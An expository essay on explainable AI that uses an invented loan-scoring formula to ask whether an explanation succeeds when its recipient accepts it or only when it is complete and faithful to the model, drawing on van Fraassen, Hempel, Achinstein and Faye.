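# Recipient acceptance versus completeness and fidelity in explanations of AI outputs

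## Explaining an AI output: who explains what to whom

An explanation of an AI output is an account, addressed to a person, of why a model returned its result. The model may be a formula that a statistician could read in a minute, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can read. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such models, and the people who receive the results often want reasons and sometimes have a right to them. For example, a lender in the United States that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

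Research on how to produce these accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. The need for them predates the term. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). The field still has no agreed test of success. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) criticizes its lack of a common definition, metrics or benchmarks. Some researchers hold that an explanation succeeds when the person who receives it finds it satisfactory, while others require it to cover what the model did and describe it accurately, regardless of who reads it.

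### A refused loan

The following case is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A lender's model takes three facts about an applicant: whether she has high debt (D), whether she lives in a postcode that the lender has flagged (P), and whether her job history is short (S). Each letter stands for 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The model returns a refusal score,

f = 0.05 + 0.2D + 0.6DP + 0.1S

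and the lender refuses every application that scores above 0.5. The term 0.6DP multiplies debt by postcode, so it adds 0.6 when both are present and nothing otherwise. With three yes-or-no facts there are only eight possible applicants.

| High debt (D) | Flagged postcode (P) | Short job history (S) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | approve |
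| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | refuse |

The lender refuses only people who have high debt and live in a flagged postcode. Job history affects the score slightly but never changes a decision.

One applicant has all three features and scores 0.95. The lender tells her "your debts are too high", and she accepts this. The explanation is true but incomplete. She would have scored 0.15 with low debt, but the lender didn't tell her that with the same debts she would have scored 0.35 and got the loan if she lived elsewhere.

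### The parties and the parts

Philosophers of science call the thing that needs explaining the *explanandum* and whatever is offered to explain it the *explanans*. In the loan case, the explanandum is the refusal and the explanans is the sentence about debts. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) adds that the two must be connected, usually by a causal link, meaning that the explanans must make a difference to the explanandum. High debt makes a difference to the refusal, and so does the postcode.

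The *explainer* gives the explanation and the *recipient* gets it (computer scientists often write "explainee"). In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and the social sciences know about explaining, Miller (2018) says that "explanation" refers to both a product and the processes around it. Someone works out the causes, selects among them, puts the selection into a statement, and conveys it to another person in something like a conversation. People who study accuracy and people who study acceptance can misunderstand each other, partly because accuracy is a property of the statement while acceptance happens in the conversation.

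The system that explains an AI output is often not the model that produced it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines the explaining system separately from the system it explains, using the example of a phone app that explains a coffee machine's behaviour. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a loan refusal letter that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a separate credit model's decision. The letter gives the risk as 70%, against a threshold of 25%, identifies the length of the loan as the main factor, and advises the applicant to request a term closer to 18 months. The language model had no part in the decision and only turned another method's numbers into prose, so there could be mistakes in either the numbers or the prose.

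Recipients also want different things from an explanation. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor inputs, the passenger wants to hear that it was saving a life, and a court wants to know who is liable for the damage to the wall. The refused applicant, an engineer at the lender and a bank regulator would differ in much the same way.

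### The output, the model and the world

Someone who asks a question about an AI system may want any of at least three different things explained, and a good answer for one may be a bad answer for another.

The applicant may want to know why she scored 0.95, which calls for a *local* explanation, or how the model works as a whole, which calls for a *global* one. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) sets out this distinction. People move from one to the other without noticing. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study designed around this confusion, in which participants saw a chart of what had contributed to the score of one refused applicant, Alex, and had to judge what they could learn from it. One question was whether on-time payment was the most important factor for all applicants, which a chart of a single score cannot show. In the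 invented case, a reader of the lender's letter might conclude that this lender refuses people with high debts, but that would be false for everyone with high debts outside the flagged postcode.

The third explanandum is the fact outside the computer that the model's score is supposed to predict, namely whether this person will repay. She may want to know why anyone would expect her not to. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The answers can differ even when the model predicts well. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a borrower has used. It can contribute heavily to a score yet add little information about default once the lender knows the borrower's payment history and recent credit inquiries.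 The invented lender's formula doesn't answer the second question, because it shows only that the flagged postcode raises the score of people in debt, not whether those people default more often.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in XAI generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works. So an explanation can be accurate even when the prediction has no sound basis. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues mention a cancer scan on which the highlighted region turned out to be the name of the hospital. The highlighting accurately showed what the model relied on, but the model was wrong to rely on it.

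Freiesleben and König also distinguish explaining a decision, which means giving the actual reasons for it, from justifying it, which means giving good reasons. In this case, high debt was an actual reason for refusing the loan and also a good one. The postcode was an actual reason too, but the lender might find it harder to defend.

### The main forms of explanation

Most methods are *post hoc*, meaning they use a separate procedure to produce an explanation afterwards for a model that was not designed to be readable. Five forms are common in the literature.

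A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it. When the refused applicant is compared with an applicant who has none of the three features, SHAP assigns 0.5 to her debt, 0.3 to her postcode and 0.1 to her job history. These contributions add up to the 0.9 difference between the two applicants' scores.

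The scores depend on what the applicant is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that every such method needs a reference point, whether or not it is stated. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who has no debt and a long job history but lives in the same flagged postcode. Debt now gets 0.8, job history 0.1 and the postcode exactly zero, although the arithmetic is correct in both comparisons.

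A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that imitates a complex one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that feeds a model many altered copies of one input, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to them, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. Among people who share the applicant's postcode and job history, the surrogate 0.15 + 0.8D reproduces the lender's scores exactly. For someone in debt with an equally short job history but a different postcode, it returns 0.95, while the real score is 0.35.

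A *rationale* is a subset of the input that someone singles out as the reason for the output. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a system to pick out a few words of a beer review that would be enough on their own to produce nearly the same predicted rating. For the appearance rating, these might be a phrase about the beer's colour. In the loan example, debt and postcode together are enough for refusal (0.85 with the job history set to zero), while debt alone gives 0.25.

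A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000, who is told that she would have got it with £45,000. This explains how the decision depends on facts about her, but not how the model works internally. Several counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision, since the applicant would also have got the loan if her debt had been low, or if she had lived at a different address.

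A *self-explanation* is a language model's written account of its own answer. It can take any of the other forms. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), for example, models had to produce edits that would change their own decisions. The refusal letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not a self-explanation, because another model made the decision. The invented lender's formula cannot produce a self-explanation, because it does not generate text.

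### Two demands on one explanation

*Acceptance* means that the recipient finds the explanation satisfactory. She may accept an explanation that she doesn't understand or that is false. The related term *plausibility* refers to how convincing an explanation is to people in general. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) similarly notes that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being true or faithful to the model.

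*Fidelity*, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. *Completeness* is how much of what produced the output it covers. Shanklin and colleagues remark that authors often use these words interchangeably, and each has several precise measures, but the loan case shows why it helps to distinguish them. The lender's sentence describes the model accurately but leaves out half of the mechanism that led to the refusal. It still meets the demand for acceptance, because the applicant is satisfied. If she wants to know what to do next, the sentence is enough, since paying off her debts would get her the loan. But if she would have objected to the use of her postcode, she doesn't know that the model used it.

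Both demands come in a strong and a weak form. The strong demand for acceptance is an *acceptance-based account* of explanation, on which something is an explanation for a person only if that person finds that it is. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, come close to this view when they write that "no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else". But they also require that the reason bear on the purpose of the question, put the hearer in a position to act in a more informed way, and at least approximate the truth.

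The weak form requires only that an explanation suit its recipient. Miller reports that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, but want one or two causes that matter to them. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying XAI methods, likewise treats explanations as shaped by recipients' beliefs and background knowledge. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *pragmatic theory of explanation* holds that an explanation answers a question asked in a particular context. The recipient's situation therefore matters, but her acceptance does not settle whether the explanation succeeds. Freiesleben and König would separate the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a given person, and someone who holds the weak form can leave the recipient out of the first question.

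The strongest demand for completeness and fidelity is that an explanation include the whole model. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) write in *Explaining Explanations* that a perfectly complete explanation reveals every mathematical operation and parameter. For the invented lender, this is one line of algebra. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, they count about 50 million learned parameters and 10 billion operations to classify one picture. They do not ask anyone to read all of that, but want explanations that can trade detail against readability, so that a user can ask for more detail.

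Ribeiro and colleagues settle for a weak form of fidelity, called local fidelity, in which the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input in question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another form, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Whether "your debts are too high" meets either standard depends on which inputs count as near or related, because it predicts the model's decisions well for applicants in the same postcode but poorly for applicants elsewhere.

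Few authors hold either strong form, but the weak forms can still conflict. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) presents this as a dilemma between explanations that are true to the model but that no one can use, and explanations that people like but that have little to do with what the model did. The invented lender could avoid the dilemma by adding one sentence about the postcode, but one sentence would not be enough for a lender whose model uses hundreds of features.

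## Explanation as an answer to a question asked in a context

The modern philosophical debate about explanation began with a theory in which the recipient plays no part. Bas van Fraassen's 1980 reply is the best-known argument for considering the recipient's situation, although readers often credit him with a stronger view than he held.

### Hempel's model

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the theory in 1948, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it. They held that an explanation is a kind of argument. Its premises, the explanans, must be true, include at least one law of nature, and logically imply the explanandum (what is being explained). For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity imply where Mars will be next year, so they will explain why it is there. Philosophers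 call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). Hempel later allowed probabilistic laws, provided the premises made the event highly probable. In both versions, someone who knew the premises would have expected the event.

Hempel knew that a person may be unable to understand an explanation, but he treated that as a fact about the person. A mathematical proof is valid whether or not a particular student can follow it, and in a passage quoted in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation* (Faye, 2019), Hempel looked for a concept of explanation that depends no more on the people asking than the concept of proof does.

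The refused loan fits this pattern if the lender's formula takes the place of a law. The formula, the applicant's high debt and her flagged postcode together imply a refusal. The formula and the debt alone don't, because the formula approves people with high debts whose postcodes aren't flagged. So "your debts are too high" is not an explanation by Hempel's standard, and her satisfaction with it makes no difference.

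Critics soon found arguments that met Hempel's conditions without explaining anything. Suppose a flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long when the sun is about 53 degrees above the horizon. Given the sun's angle, anyone can calculate the shadow's length from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Both calculations meet his conditions, but while the height explains the shadow's length, the shadow's length doesn't seem to explain the height. Philosophers call this the asymmetry of explanation.

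Other cases are explanations but do not meet the conditions. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and few of them do. A doctor would tell a patient that he has paresis because he had syphilis, even though the syphilis did not make paresis probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel replied that the asymmetry raises only a practical question about which explanations are useful. Almost everyone who tried to improve on his model considered the asymmetry a real fault.

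### The three parts of a why-question

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express several different questions. One example, which he takes from unpublished work by Bengt Hansson, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer for someone who wants to know why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but a bad answer for someone who wants to know why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden.

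Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question as a set of three things, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the *topic*, the fact the person wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, a set of propositions containing P and its alternatives. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of reason the person is asking for. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. A father who asks his son why the porch light is on probably wants to hear that they are expecting company. Answering that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb would be appropriate if they were rewiring the house, but otherwise it would be cheeky.

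The words of a question seldom state all three parts. The rest comes from the context, which includes who is speaking, what they have been discussing and what they take for granted. Van Fraassen applies this to the example of paresis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has the disease and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if someone has just remarked that every member of the son's country club has untreated syphilis, and then asks why only the son has paresis, the question has no known medical answer. Philosophers had felt that syphilis both did and did not explain the illness because they had treated these two questions as one.

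An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". A person who gives it asserts that P is true, the alternatives are false, and A is true. The word "because" means only that A bears the relation R to the topic and the contrast class, which makes A the kind of reason requested.

Some why-questions deserve no answer because they do not arise in the context where they are asked. Let K be the background theories and facts that the parties to a conversation accept. The question of why P is true rather than its alternatives arises only if K implies that P is true and the alternatives are false, and leaves open that some relevant reason is true. For example, followers of Aristotle asked followers of Galileo why a body keeps moving when nothing pushes it. The Galileans rejected the question because in the new physics such motion needed no explanation.

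### Several questions about one refusal

The applicant has high debts, a flagged postcode and a short job history, and the model gave her a score of 0.95. Her question depends on the comparison she has in mind.

| She asks why | The comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| the lender refused her and not her neighbour | He has low debts, the same postcode and a short job history, and scored 0.15 | Her debts |
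| the lender refused her and not her cousin | The cousin has high debts, an unflagged postcode and a short job history, and scored 0.35 | Her postcode |
| she scored 0.95 and not 0.85 | The lower score is what the formula gives with a long job history | Her job history |
| the lender refused her and not her colleague | The colleague has high debts, a flagged postcode and a long job history, and scored 0.85 | None, because the lender refused them both |

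The answers about debt and postcode are both true of the model. Van Fraassen makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson of a death on the road. A physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and imagines a clear view of the road, whereas the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and imagines better brakes. Similarly, someone who cites debt takes the applicant's postcode as given and imagines her with lower debts, while someone who cites postcode takes her debts as given and imagines her at another address.

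Van Fraassen rejects the idea that these are fragments of one complete explanation, which an all-knowing being would possess. He argues that a being with no particular interests would never ask a why-question, and that if it did have interests, its questions would depend on context as much as anyone's. It would have all the information needed to answer any question, but he holds that information is an explanation only relative to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. On this view, printing every parameter of a model would give people the material for explanations but would not itself explain anything.

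### Judging the answers

Van Fraassen gives three ways to judge an answer, and admits to less confidence in them than in the rest of his theory.

One is to ask how probable A is, given the background knowledge. If K implies that A is false, the answer is out.

Another is to ask how far A favours the topic over its rivals. The person asking already knows that P happened, and if that knowledge stayed in the calculation, P would have a probability of 1 and no answer could favour it further. So the judge must use only a part of the background that doesn't imply P, which van Fraassen writes as K(Q). An answer gets the highest marks if K(Q) and A together imply that the topic is true and its rivals false. Otherwise it gets marks for shifting probability towards the topic and away from the rivals.

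An answer can favour the topic over its alternatives even while making the topic less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes, of which ten have a probability of 0.099 each and the remaining 990 share the last 0.01. The outcome that occurred is one of the ten. After the answer, its probability is 0.090 and every other outcome has a probability of about 0.001. It is slightly less probable than before, but it has gone from being as probable as its closest rival to being about 99 times as probable. Hempel's demand for high probability would exclude this answer, although the answer singles out what happened very well.

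The last way is to compare A with other possible answers, since one answer can make another irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If the university rejects Janet, who applied to study history, "because she applied in history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman". Once we know her department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability that she was rejected, so philosophers say that the department *screens off* her sex. Suppose the invented lender refuses tenants more often than homeowners, and only because more tenants have high debts and live in flagged postcodes. "Because you rent" would then predict refusals quite well, but an applicant's debts and postcode would screen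 off the fact that they rent.

In the loan case, when the applicant compares herself with her neighbour, the background includes the formula, his low debts and the postcode they share. Together with her high debts, these facts imply that the lender refuses her and approves him, so citing her debts gets the highest marks. When she compares herself with her cousin, the background already includes the high debts of both, so mentioning them again does not help explain why the lender refused her rather than her cousin.

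### What van Fraassen leaves to the recipient

None of these tests depends on whether the recipient is satisfied. Van Fraassen also writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and he uses context only to select among the scientifically relevant factors. The applicant might be content to hear that the lender refused her because of her star sign, but the formula doesn't use star signs. The answer about her postcode would still answer her question about her cousin, even though she might find it outrageous and refuse to listen to it.

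The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory "deeply subjectivist" because people with different background assumptions may rate the same explanation differently. That is true, but the theory makes explanation depend on what people know and ask, not on what pleases them. The applicant and the lender's engineer could disagree about an answer because only one of them has seen the formula, and showing it to the other might end the disagreement.

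Van Fraassen's use of "acceptance" may add to the confusion, because he means a scientist's attitude to a theory. To accept a theory, in his sense, is to believe that it fits everything observable and to commit to working with it. He also holds that a false theory can explain, and gives the example of Newton's theory, which explained the tides although it is incorrect. This point concerns the background theory, and an answer is still false if the particular reason A is false.

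### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen's treatment of the flagpole puzzle is more controversial. He believes the asymmetry comes from the relevance relation, which context supplies. If so, a change of context should sometimes reverse the asymmetry, and he wrote a short story to show that it can.

The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower moves towards them. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier replies that he built it in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The length of the shadow follows from that height, the sun's course and the laws of trigonometry. That night a maid tells the narrator that the tower instead marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a servant he had loved. He had sworn that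 at sunset each day its shadow would fall on the terrace where he had first told her he loved her, so he had to build it high enough for the shadow to reach. The maid's account reverses the Chevalier's order of explanation, because it explains the tower's height by where the shadow had to fall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply from several critics, including Kitcher and Salmon (1987) in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. They argue that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of that length, not the shadow itself, made the tower tall, and that this desire came before the tower. In both accounts, the height causes the shadow, whatever question is being asked.

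This reply seems right about causes, and van Fraassen himself says that the relevant factor in the maid's account is a person's desires. The story shows that someone can properly explain a height by mentioning a shadow, but not that the direction of causation depends on the audience. Similarly, suppose the lender in the loan example chose the term 0.6DP because it wanted to refuse indebted people from one part of town. Someone could then properly answer a journalist who asks why the formula contains that term by mentioning the refusals it was meant to produce. But the lender's wish would have led to the term, and the term would still produce the refusals.

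### Could anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon's main objection concerns the relevance relation R. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and wants the answer in terms of astral influence. The topic and the contrast class are ordinary, but R is a relation between the positions of the stars and planets and the day a person dies. A true description of the sky on that day bears this relation to the topic, so it counts as a relevant answer.

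The problem is general because van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on what R can be. Take any two truths, such as that the lender refused the applicant and that Paris is the capital of France. Someone can define a relation that connects the second to the first and connects nothing else to it. Relative to that relation, the fact about Paris is the only relevant answer to the question of why the lender refused her. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen must either limit R or accept that any truth can count as explaining any other. But limiting R would mean admitting that theories can have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which his philosophy of science denies.

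Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen did limit R when he made scientific relevance a condition of explanatory relevance. Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the interests of the person asking only select among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy, as his critics would. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the critics misunderstood the role of context. He adds that one can hold a pragmatic theory of explanation without sharing van Fraassen's wider doubts about the unobservable things that scientific theories describe.

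Van Fraassen's text doesn't fully fit this defence. When he discusses why an electrical conductor in a power station became warped, he says that a request for the events leading up to it would let in "even spells cast by witches", since answers are evaluated later. If relevance works that way, the astrological answer might count as relevant, but it would still do badly when evaluated. The description of the sky is true, but on accepted science it doesn't make Kennedy's death on that day any more probable than his death on another. So the theory can exclude astrology either as irrelevant or as a poor answer, and it relies on accepted science in both cases.

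This leads to another objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If accepted science determines which relations count as relevant, then a scientific explanation is one that uses accepted claims and a kind of relevance that science accepts. This is not quite trivial, but it is much less than most people want from a theory of explanation. Scientists sometimes agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains some phenomenon, and van Fraassen's theory doesn't help them settle the disagreement. His defenders can answer that nobody has found a better general account of relevance, so there may not be one.

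The complaint matters for AI. The invented lender's formula shows which facts about an applicant can affect the decision, and it excludes star signs and the capital of France. But researchers may have every parameter of a large neural network and still disagree about whether a list of feature attributions, a counterfactual or something else explains an output. Telling them that the answer must bear the appropriate relevance relation to the question would not settle their disagreement.

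### The defence by comparison with Railton

Salmon hoped to supply the missing objectivity with Peter Railton's idea that behind every explanation is an *ideal explanatory text* containing everything relevant to the event. Lloyd and Anderson argue that this would change nothing in practice. Because nobody can look up the ideal text, scientists have to rely on the theories they currently accept when deciding which requests for explanation to take up, giving explanations, and judging them.

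They illustrate this with three people discussing a study of smoking. Bill notices that only one member of a group developed lung cancer and asks for an explanation in terms of smoking history. Jane, who holds a theory on which smoking is relevant, replies that this person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. If his only ground is what a tarot reader told him, he can't reject Bill's question and can only say that he doesn't know the answer. If he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he may reject it. So whether someone may reject a question depends on the theories available to him, not just on how firmly he believes something.

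Lloyd and Anderson accept that, on this defence, a person with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question about Kennedy. Explanation is then relative to a community's theories, including the mistaken ones. But realists want to be able to say that the community was wrong about what explained what, even if nobody at the time could have known.

The realist has a better case than usual with an AI model. Lloyd and Anderson's argument depends on nobody being able to consult a full account of nature. But the lender has its formula on file, and an engineer can change one fact about an applicant and run it again. If everyone at the lender believed that the model ignored postcodes, they would all accept the answer about debt to the question about the cousin, and an engineer could show in a minute that they were wrong. A neural network can be tested too, though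 the results are harder to interpret.

### Explaining as something people do

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, which he compares with warning and promising. People do all three by saying something in the right circumstances with the right intention, and philosophers call such acts illocutionary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a speaker explains something only if she intends her words to make it understandable, by bringing someone to know that what she says is a correct answer to the question. Faye gives a further condition, that the speaker must believe her answer is correct.

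These conditions concern the speaker's intentions and beliefs, so her words can count as an explanation even if the listener doesn't understand or accept them. The conditions also imply that a SHAP chart explains nothing by itself, since it has no intentions. If anyone explains the refusal, it is the person who shows the applicant the chart to help her understand why she was refused.

According to Achinstein, a person understands why Nero fiddled only if there is an informative proposition, such as that the reason Nero fiddled was that he was happy, which they know to be a correct answer. "Mr. Pheeper died because Mr. Pheeper ceased to live" doesn't qualify, because the listener learns nothing from it. He thinks that even an informative answer, such as 186,000 miles per second, does little to explain the speed of light to someone who can't comprehend so large a number. It may help to say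 instead that light could go round the earth seven and a half times in a second.

He also separates a correct explanation, which gives a true and relevant answer, from a good one, which also follows what he calls *instructions*. These depend on what the person asking wants to do. Someone who asks why the power has gone out at home usually wants to get it back on. An answer that derives the absence of current from Maxwell's equations could be correct without helping them do that. Similarly, the lender's formula is a correct account of the refusal, but it is a poor explanation for an applicant who can't read algebra and wants to know how to get a loan.

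This separation is useful because it takes the recipient's needs into account without making truth depend on them. But Achinstein's account of understanding has problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is too vague about which propositions are informative enough, and suggests that he has described the process of explaining without saying what makes an explanation work. Faye doubts that understanding requires knowledge of the correct answer, since scientists often can't know whether their answers are true. He also repeats Salmon's objection that it is circular to define a relevant answer as one that the listener knows to be correct.

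### Relevance and persuasion

Faye takes the communicative side further by treating explanation as a form of rhetoric, which responds to a gap in someone's knowledge and aims to change what that person believes. He distinguishes *explanatory relevance* from *explanatory force*. An answer is relevant if it fits the question, the background of the person asking, and the facts that prompted it. It has force if and only if it persuades the audience that it is correct.

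Faye's example is a man who comes home with lipstick on his collar. He tells his wife that the bus stopped abruptly and a woman's face bumped into his shoulder. The story is false, and his wife doesn't believe it. Faye still counts it as an explanation, though one that lacks force, because it describes a way the lipstick could have got there. He also thinks aliens are a relevant, though highly improbable, explanation of patterns in English cornfields, while the height of the Eiffel Tower could not explain them at all.

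An explanation's force depends partly on who gives it. In the early years of relativity theory, Planck and Einstein each worked out how the laws of heat should apply to moving bodies, and many textbooks adopted their treatment. H. Ott and H. Arzeliès found it unsatisfactory only in the 1960s. Faye attributes the delay partly to Planck's and Einstein's reputations.

Even in Faye's theory, then, acceptance makes an explanation succeed but doesn't turn an answer into an explanation, since the wife rejects something that already is one. But his theory allows a false explanation to succeed. Suppose the lender's letter gives as its reason a missed payment that never happened, and the applicant believes it. The answer is false by van Fraassen's definition, but by Faye's it is a relevant explanation with full explanatory force. Faye does say that nobody wants a false explanation, because it would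 mislead anyone who acted on it, and the applicant might well spend weeks trying to correct her payment record. But that is a reason to want truth in addition to explanatory force, because his definition of force doesn't require truth.

He is also unclear about who decides what is relevant. He says that the real world constrains relevance, but he also describes an explanation as a response that is "considered to be relevant". If it is the recipient who considers it relevant, the theory is closer to an acceptance-based account than the lipstick example suggests.

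### Where interests come in

Achinstein (1985) remarks in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* that critics and defenders of the standard models may mean different things by "pragmatic". The word can mean useful for some human goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hempel's model is pragmatic in that sense, since it ties explanation to prediction. In the other sense, an account is pragmatic if it has to mention the psychology or circumstances of particular people.

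Even in that second sense, it matters what role people's interests play. They may determine which question is asked. One audience wants to know about the photoelectric effect and another about the bending of starlight, and the applicant may ask about her neighbour or about her cousin. Hempel could accept all of this without changing his theory. He could not accept that whether an answer explains still depends on the audience's interests once the question is fully specified.

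The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads van Fraassen as making the more radical claim that people's interests help settle whether an answer explains. Whether he does depends largely on whether the relevance relation, R, is part of the question. If a question consists only of a topic and a contrast class, interests do help settle whether an answer explains, because they supply R. But van Fraassen makes R part of the question. On his definition, people who want different kinds of reason have asked different questions, and each question can have an answer that is correct whoever asks it.

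Interests can still affect how an answer is judged, but only through the choice of K(Q), the background facts used to judge it. Van Fraassen says that context must determine this choice, and that neither he nor anyone else can say much about how. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approved her, and wants to know which of her features was responsible. If the background includes her postcode but not her debts, adding her debts implies the refusal, so her debts are the best answer. If it includes her debts but not her postcode, her postcode is the best answer. The best answer changes even though the topic, the contrast class and the relevance relation stay the same.

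The formula limits this freedom. Her job history never changes a decision, whatever else the background includes, and her star sign never even changes a score. A purely acceptance-based account would remove those limits. If the applicant found the answer about her star sign satisfactory, that answer would explain the refusal for her. Besold and Uckelman defend a qualified version of this account.

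## Whether the recipient's acceptance makes something an explanation

Besold and Uckelman object to the way philosophers have usually treated explanation, as a relation between facts that holds or fails to hold regardless of who is asking. Their main example is Robert Nozick, who supposed that a single relation of correct explanation orders all truths, and that no two truths explain each other. Besold and Uckelman doubt this even in mathematics. Mathematicians can derive the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma from each other, so each can explain the other, and a student's view of which explains which may depend on which she learned first.

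They also think such a relation is of little use to anyone who has to explain automated decisions. A bank that tells an applicant "the algorithm's output was no" has given her a reason for the refusal but hasn't explained it, any more than a parent explains a rule about sweets by saying "because I said so".

### Why the car is red

Besold and Uckelman list five answers to the question of why a car is red, and describe a setting for each. In a physics class, the car is red because it reflects light with a wavelength of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres. Police officers looking for a blue car who find a red one with the right number plate want to hear that someone painted it. In a workshop that is painting red cars blue, the answer is that nobody has painted this one yet. A dealer selling a red version of a model that usually comes in blue might mention the buyer's favourite colour. Friends who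 know that the owner prefers other colours want to hear that the dealer had only red cars left.

All five answers are reasons, and all could be true of one car. Which of them explains its colour depends on what the person asking knows, why she is asking, and what she hopes to do with the answer. Van Fraassen could agree, because he would say that people in these settings are asking different questions. But Besold and Uckelman make the hearer's gain part of what an explanation is. They set three conditions for a reason to count as an explanation in a given context:

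- It must be relevant to the purpose of the question.
- It must give the hearer the power to act in a more informed way.
- It must be at least approximately true.

Under the second condition, the answer about wavelengths explains nothing to someone who has no concept of a wavelength, because she can't use it. The third condition deliberately requires less than truth. Physicists replaced their model of the atom several times in the twentieth century, and Besold and Uckelman argue that it makes no sense to speak of increasing explanatory power if the earlier, inaccurate models explained nothing.

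They conclude that nobody can determine for another person whether something is an explanation. The designer of a decision system therefore can't give it one answer that is sure to explain a decision to everyone. In steps, the argument is:

1. A reason explains something to a person only if it serves her purpose in asking and lets her act in a more informed way.
2. Whether it does so depends on what she already knows and believes, and on what she wants.
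3. Her knowledge, beliefs and wants are private.
4. So nobody else can determine whether the reason is an explanation for her.

### Where the argument falls short

Step 2 is plausible, but something can depend on a person's state without depending on her opinion. Whether glasses suit someone depends on her eyes, but an optician can measure her eyes, and she may be wrong to think she sees well. Similarly, a teacher can find out whether a pupil knows what a wavelength is. So step 3 is too strong. Learning what someone else knows or wants is often hard, but people do it all the time by asking.

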